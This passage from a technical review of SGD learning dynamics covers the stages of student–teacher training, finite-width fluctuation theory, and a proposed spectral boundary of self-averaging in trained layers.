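| Quadratic | N²/η | The teacher's weights up to a rotation among the units | Closed equations for m₂, assuming Gaussian overlaps |
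| Specialisation | K^(1+r/2)/[η(log K)^((r−2)/2)] | Individual teacher units | Estimate of the onset, no closed equations |
| Refinement | After specialisation | The exact directions of the matched units | Approximate equations for the matched overlaps |

In the linear stage, m₁(R) approaches m₁(T) exponentially, at a rate of 2ηc₁²/N per example. The quadratic stage requires assuming that the overlaps themselves, taken a few at a time, behave like jointly Gaussian random numbers, whereas at fixed K the local fields are Gaussian and the overlaps are nearly fixed numbers. With this assumption, the higher products of overlaps in the equation for m₂ can be written in terms of m₁ and m₂. Histograms from a network with 200 hidden units and 50 inputs support the assumption before specialisation.

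For ReLU units, the formula gives an error of 0.68 at the start and 0.02 after the quadratic stage, so the first two moments account for about 97 percent of the possible improvement. Through the end of that stage, the predicted error agreed closely with simulations of networks with 400 hidden units and 100 inputs. For an activation function with only linear and quadratic terms, the agreement lasted until the error reached zero.

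The remaining error falls only when student units align with individual teacher units. Each student unit starts this stage with small overlaps with K teacher units and tends to align with the one it overlaps most. For K = 400, the largest overlap is about three times a typical one. A small overlap grows at a rate proportional to its (r − 1)th power, as for a single unit with information exponent r.

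The step size η matters more during specialisation than in the first two stages, where it can go to zero slowly, for example as 1/log N. During specialisation, noise shrinks small overlaps, and η must be at most of order (log K/K)^((r−2)/2) to keep this effect weaker than their growth. The number of examples then rises to order K^r/(log K)^(r−2), which is, up to logarithms, K times as many as a single unit with information exponent r requires.

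In simulations with K = N up to 560, however, the onset of specialisation followed the formula in the table at a constant η of 0.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "quadratic shielding". Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, errors in these parts correct themselves quickly, which removes much of the noise that would otherwise build up in the individual overlaps. They estimate that, for ReLU units, this raises the largest usable η by a factor of about 75 without changing how it depends on K. The calculation assumes that the weights satisfy the linear and quadratic constraints exactly, and the measured drift of the overlaps supports this approximation.

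None of this proves self-averaging at proportional width. Zhou and colleagues assume that the moments become deterministic, and cite the theorems for few hidden units as motivation. They also tried describing the later stages with five order parameters, using a Gaussian for most overlaps and a single value for the matched ones. This description reproduced runs in which every student unit started partly aligned with its own teacher unit, but it cannot describe how such alignment first arises.

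Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, prove a theorem for K proportional to N, but with a fixed number of teacher directions. The student averages its units' outputs, both layers learn, and the first-layer step size is η/K, which is of the critical order 1/N. They replace the update of the perpendicular parts with Gaussian noise plus a drift with the same mean as the original update. For smooth activation functions, the largest difference between the test errors of the original and modified processes over any fixed multiple of N examples tends to zero in probability. Both processes are random and have about KN variables, so the theorem does not by itself reduce training to a few order parameters.

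Their analysis also shows that the units' perpendicular parts do not stay independent at the critical step size, because every example moves all units along the same input. In simulations with K = N = 1000 and 2,000 examples, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of overlaps between these parts reached 63, compared with an upper edge of 4 at the start. It grew roughly in proportion to N, so typical overlaps between units stayed at about 0.06 instead of vanishing. This does not contradict the reduction by Arnaboldi and colleagues, which requires γ/K to be small, whereas here the corresponding ratio stays constant.

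Demir and Doğan argue that these correlations make the output more variable and so increase the test error. Freezing the perpendicular directions improved a ReLU student in their simulations, but it also stopped the perpendicular parts from growing longer, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Fluctuations at finite width

Finite-width networks with different random starting weights follow different learning curves even when they see the same data. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) calculates this variation for networks with K units in every layer and a fixed training set. The order parameters are the network's outputs on the examples and its kernels. A kernel's value for two examples is the product of a unit's activities, or of its gradients, on those examples, averaged over the units. Over random starts, the probability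 of a set of order parameters q is proportional to e^(K·S(q)) for some function S. For large K, this distribution concentrates around the maximum of S, with approximately Gaussian deviations of order 1/√K.

The covariance of these deviations has the form (1/K)·D⁻¹κ(D⁻¹)ᵀ. The matrix κ describes the noise from averaging over finitely many units, and D describes how a deviation in one order parameter affects the others, across layers and over time. In the equation for fluctuations at finite N, the new noise has the same role as κ, and the amplification has the same role as D.

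The calculation is simplest in "lazy" training, where the weights move so little that the kernels stay at their random initial values. Suppose one component of the error decays as e^(−λt), and λ varies between random initializations with a relative standard deviation of 1/√K. When the error of an infinitely wide network has fallen to 5 percent of its initial value, λt is about 3, and the relative scatter between networks is about 3/√K, or 30 percent for K = 100. The average error over these networks is also about 5 percent above the infinite-width value, because slow networks raise the average more than fast ones lower it. As K grows, the scatter shrinks as 1/√K and the shift in the average shrinks as 1/K.

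When the units learn features of the data, the kernels change during training, and fluctuations in the kernels influence fluctuations in the outputs. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that stronger feature learning reduces the variance of the final outputs of two-layer networks. In deeper networks, kernel fluctuations can accumulate from layer to layer.

The leading correction works well for simple tasks. For lazy ReLU networks with 100 hidden units and ten training examples, it predicted the variance across 500 random starts. With more training data or more realistic tasks, higher-order corrections also matter. Even when averaged over random starts, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, learned at a noticeably different speed from the infinite-width limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute this to a shift in the average kernel, which averaging over networks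 cannot remove.

### A proposed boundary of self-averaging

In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (November 2026), Martin proposed that learning is strongest at the boundary where self-averaging stops. The proposal concerns the weight matrix W, with N rows, of one layer in a trained network. The large eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N often follow a power law with density proportional to λ^(−a). In well-trained layers, a is often close to 2.

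Martin measures the strength of a layer by the average of its large eigenvalues. Under the power law, the eigenvalues between Λ and 2Λ contribute an amount proportional to Λ^(2−a). When a is above 2, this contribution shrinks as Λ grows, so a few large eigenvalues don't dominate the average. When a = 2, every such band contributes equally. When a is below 2, the largest eigenvalues dominate, and the average could vary strongly between training runs. Martin identifies this case with overfitting.

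The evidence includes fitted exponents for thousands of layers in hundreds of models, and a long training run of a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network's training accuracy became perfect after about 10⁵ steps, and its test accuracy peaked near 10⁶ steps and then dropped. The average exponent approached 2 as the test accuracy rose, but fell below 2 only after the test accuracy had started to drop. An earlier sign was unusually large eigenvalues in randomly shuffled copies of the weight matrices. Martin suggests that these anomalies also distort the fitted exponent and delay its fall.

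Self-averaging concerns how much repeated runs differ as the layer grows, but a fitted exponent describes only a single trained layer. A direct test would be to train many networks at several widths and measure whether the relative variance stops shrinking near a = 2. The boundary also depends on how self-averaging is defined. If the eigenvalues were independent draws from the power law, their average would converge in probability for any a above 2, but its variance would be infinite for a up to 3. Eigenvalues of a trained layer are not independent, so neither threshold carries over directly.

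Martin presents the link between a = 2 and good layers as an empirical observation that the scaling argument supports but does not prove. Martin also claims more broadly that learning at this boundary is a fundamental property of all related learning algorithms. The student–teacher models do not support this broader claim. For example, the noiseless linear rule learns fastest at η = 1, and the relative variance of its error there still vanishes like 1/N at any fixed learning time.
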